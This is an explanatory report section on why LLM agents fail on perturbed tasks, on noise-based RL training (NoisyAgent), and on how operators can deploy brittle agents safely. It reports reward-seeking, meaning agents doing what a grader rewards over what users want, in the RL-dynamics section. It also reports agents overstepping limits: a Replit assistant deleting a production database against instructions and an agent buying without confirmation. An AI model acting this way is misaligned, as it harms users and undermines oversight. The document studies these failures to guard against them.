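Finally, an agent may have the ability and knowledge it needs but fail to check its inputs. Accepting a corrupted value was the most common first error in Xu and colleagues' audit. A general warning helped in the ToolMaze tests, which suggests that some of this failure is habit.

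Each explanation predicts that a different repair will work.

| Explanation | Repair that should restore success | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Bring back the familiar cue, even though the solution doesn't need it | The agent follows the cue when it points to a wrong answer |
| Fixed interface | Convert the new names and formats back to the old ones | Unrelated tasks that use the same tools fail and recover together |
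| Missing knowledge | State the missing fact in the instructions | The agent can't answer a direct question about that fact |
| Failure to check | Warn that inputs may be wrong, without saying which | The trace shows an implausible value passing without comment |

A drop can have several of these causes at once. In the invented airline example, the harness removed the evening flights, but an agent that noticed the list ending at 2 p.m. could have asked for the rest. Raising the limit would fix this failure, but the agent's poor checking could still cause others.

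### Training with added noise

If the cause is a shortcut or a habit, developers can try to train it away. *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026) tests NoisyAgent, a method that trains agents on tasks that include the kinds of problems real users and tools cause. The paper is from the Chinese company Meituan and several universities.

A second language model generates the noise. Before a task starts, it can make the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. During the task, it can replace a tool's result with an error or with an incomplete, misleading or padded answer. The goal of the task stays the same, so the grading remains valid.

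#### The training objective

NoisyAgent modifies a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model makes 64 attempts at each practice task, and each attempt receives a reward, *r*. The method then calculates the attempt's advantage, *A*, which measures how much better it did than others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. It does so by increasing the average, over all attempts and all the tokens in them, of

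min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

Here ρ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range around 1, so that no single attempt changes the model too much.

NoisyAgent changes how *A* is calculated by putting clean and noisy attempts at the same task in separate groups. Suppose 32 clean attempts succeed 75% of the time and 32 noisy ones succeed 25% of the time. In a single group, every success would have an advantage of 1. With separate groups, a noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and a clean success only 0.58. The model therefore gets three times as much credit for succeeding in the harder conditions, and clean attempts no longer get more credit on average just because they are easier.

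Training starts without noise. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within five percentage points of the rate on attempts without noise, the software makes the noise more severe and adds it to more attempts, up to half of them.

#### Gains on noisy and clean tasks

The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on τ²-bench and VitaBench with and without added noise. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B after ordinary reinforcement learning and after noise training. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over four runs.

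| Tasks | Ordinary training: clean → noisy | Relative drop | Noise training: clean → noisy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.6 → 37.7 | 36% | 60.3 → 43.2 | 28% |
| Airline | 46.5 → 39.0 | 16% | 49.5 → 46.0 | 7% |
| Telecom | 43.9 → 39.3 | 11% | 45.4 → 43.4 | 4% |
| Food delivery | 27.3 → 23.8 | 13% | 29.0 → 28.8 | 1% |
| In-store services | 30.5 → 17.5 | 43% | 32.3 → 22.0 | 32% |
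| Travel | 9.0 → 7.5 | 17% | 9.8 → 9.5 | 3% |

Noise training raised the larger model's scores by an average of 4.7 points under noise and 1.8 without it, and the smaller model's by 3.8 and 1.3. Individual comparisons are imprecise; on the 50 airline tasks, for example, with four attempts at each, a seven-point gap is less than two standard errors. But scores were higher with noise training in all 12 comparisons under noise and all 12 without it, which is unlikely to be chance. Noise training therefore reduces brittleness, though large drops remained on retail and in-store tasks.

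The benefit of training with noise depends heavily on how many attempts contain it. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 11.75% before any training, 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full method, which adds noise to at most half of the attempts and gradually increases its difficulty. When every attempt contained noise, the model scored only 13.25%, less than after training without noise. The gradual increase mattered less, since the model still scored 20.0% when the difficulty of the noise was fixed.

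Training also cut the smaller model's tool calls on noisy retail tasks from 13.9 to 11.4 per task, but it made replies about twice as long. The team interprets this as clearer communication that makes some calls unnecessary. Longer replies could also annoy customers, which the success rate doesn't measure.

#### Noise that training did not include

The agents were trained in synthetic environments and tested in different ones, so the gains carried over to new tasks and tools. The evidence that they carry over to new kinds of noise is much weaker, because the noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which shares several authors with the training study and uses nearly the same categories of noise. The benchmark does include two user behaviours missing from the training list, changing the subject and testing the limits of the agent's knowledge, but the main results don't report them separately.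 A better test would leave one kind of noise, such as misleading tool results, out of training and measure performance on it alone.

### More varied training can also favour seeking reward

Another approach is to vary the whole environment, which is how researchers got the CoinRun agent to look for the coin. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that developers now train language model agents on about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning uses more computing power than the initial training on text. A large number of environments doesn't guarantee variety, however, because they may all share the same shortcut, as the original CoinRun levels did.

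Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. These strategies include tracking the ball in Breakout, which works at any paddle height, and working out what the grader will reward and then doing it.

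An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simpler model to show how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practice in one environment improves a local trick by 1 unit there and by 0.01 in every other environment, and improves a general strategy by 0.5 units there and by 0.2 in every other environment. With practice in *N* environments, the trick improves in each one by 1 + 0.01(*N* − 1) and the general strategy by 0.5 + 0.2(*N* − 1). The trick improves faster with up to three environments, and the general strategy with four or more. Splitting a fixed amount of practice between the environments would shrink both figures by the same factor, so the crossover would not move.

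In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could win even when it was very rare at the start, if the training was varied enough. This result depends on assuming that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that improving at the task itself never helps the reward-seeking strategy. The author considers these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. The result also requires reward-seeking to transfer between environments at least about as well as ordinary skills do, which nobody has established.

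Evidence that such training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction directly, because both compare different amounts of training rather than how varied the training was.

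A reward-seeking agent can look robust in every environment that has a grader, but it may behave differently in real work, where nobody grades each booking. Developers who vary training to remove shortcuts should therefore also test the agent on tasks where satisfying the grader and helping the user require different actions.

### Using an agent that is still brittle

Some brittleness will usually remain after these repairs. How much an operator can accept depends on whether someone can catch the agent's mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a clerk who checks its work, but unacceptable if it changes bookings without review.

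The operator can start by narrowing the agent's job. If the failures come from tickets with several airlines, the agent can handle simple tickets and pass the rest to staff. The harness should enforce such limits, since the model may not follow instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. An agent without a delete tool can't delete a database, and software that holds every payment until a person approves it prevents unconfirmed purchases.

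Human approval takes time, so the operator has to choose which actions need it. An agent's own confidence is an uncertain guide, since in the Princeton tests recent models were better than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. The type of action may be a better guide. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations for all the models on τ-bench, so it makes sense to require approval for payments.

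#### Setting a threshold

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest minimum scores for moving an agent from a trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification. Thresholds should apply to the agent's score on perturbed inputs as well as the relative drop.

Showing that a serious error is rare takes far more testing than estimating an average success rate. If an agent makes a certain error 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without that error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An operator therefore needs about 300 error-free tasks to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as sure that it is below 0.1%. Repeating the same few tasks would not be equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, so passing a threshold should be necessary for deployment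 but not sufficient.

#### Watching for changes and retesting

A test result applies to the conditions at the time of the test. Software can detect some changes directly, for example by raising an alert when a tool returns an unfamiliar field or a new date format. To catch other changes, the operator can run a fixed set of practice bookings every day on a copy of the database. If the agent normally succeeds on 90% of 100 such tasks, the daily success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. A fall to 80% would be noticeable within a day, while a fall to 88% would take weeks of results to confirm.

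The operator should rerun the full comparison of original and altered tasks after any update to the model, harness, tools or written policy. Some of the altered tasks should be new each time. Otherwise, engineers who adjust the harness after every failure may end up fitting it to the tests, as the coding agents in AgentSWE did with their visible examples.
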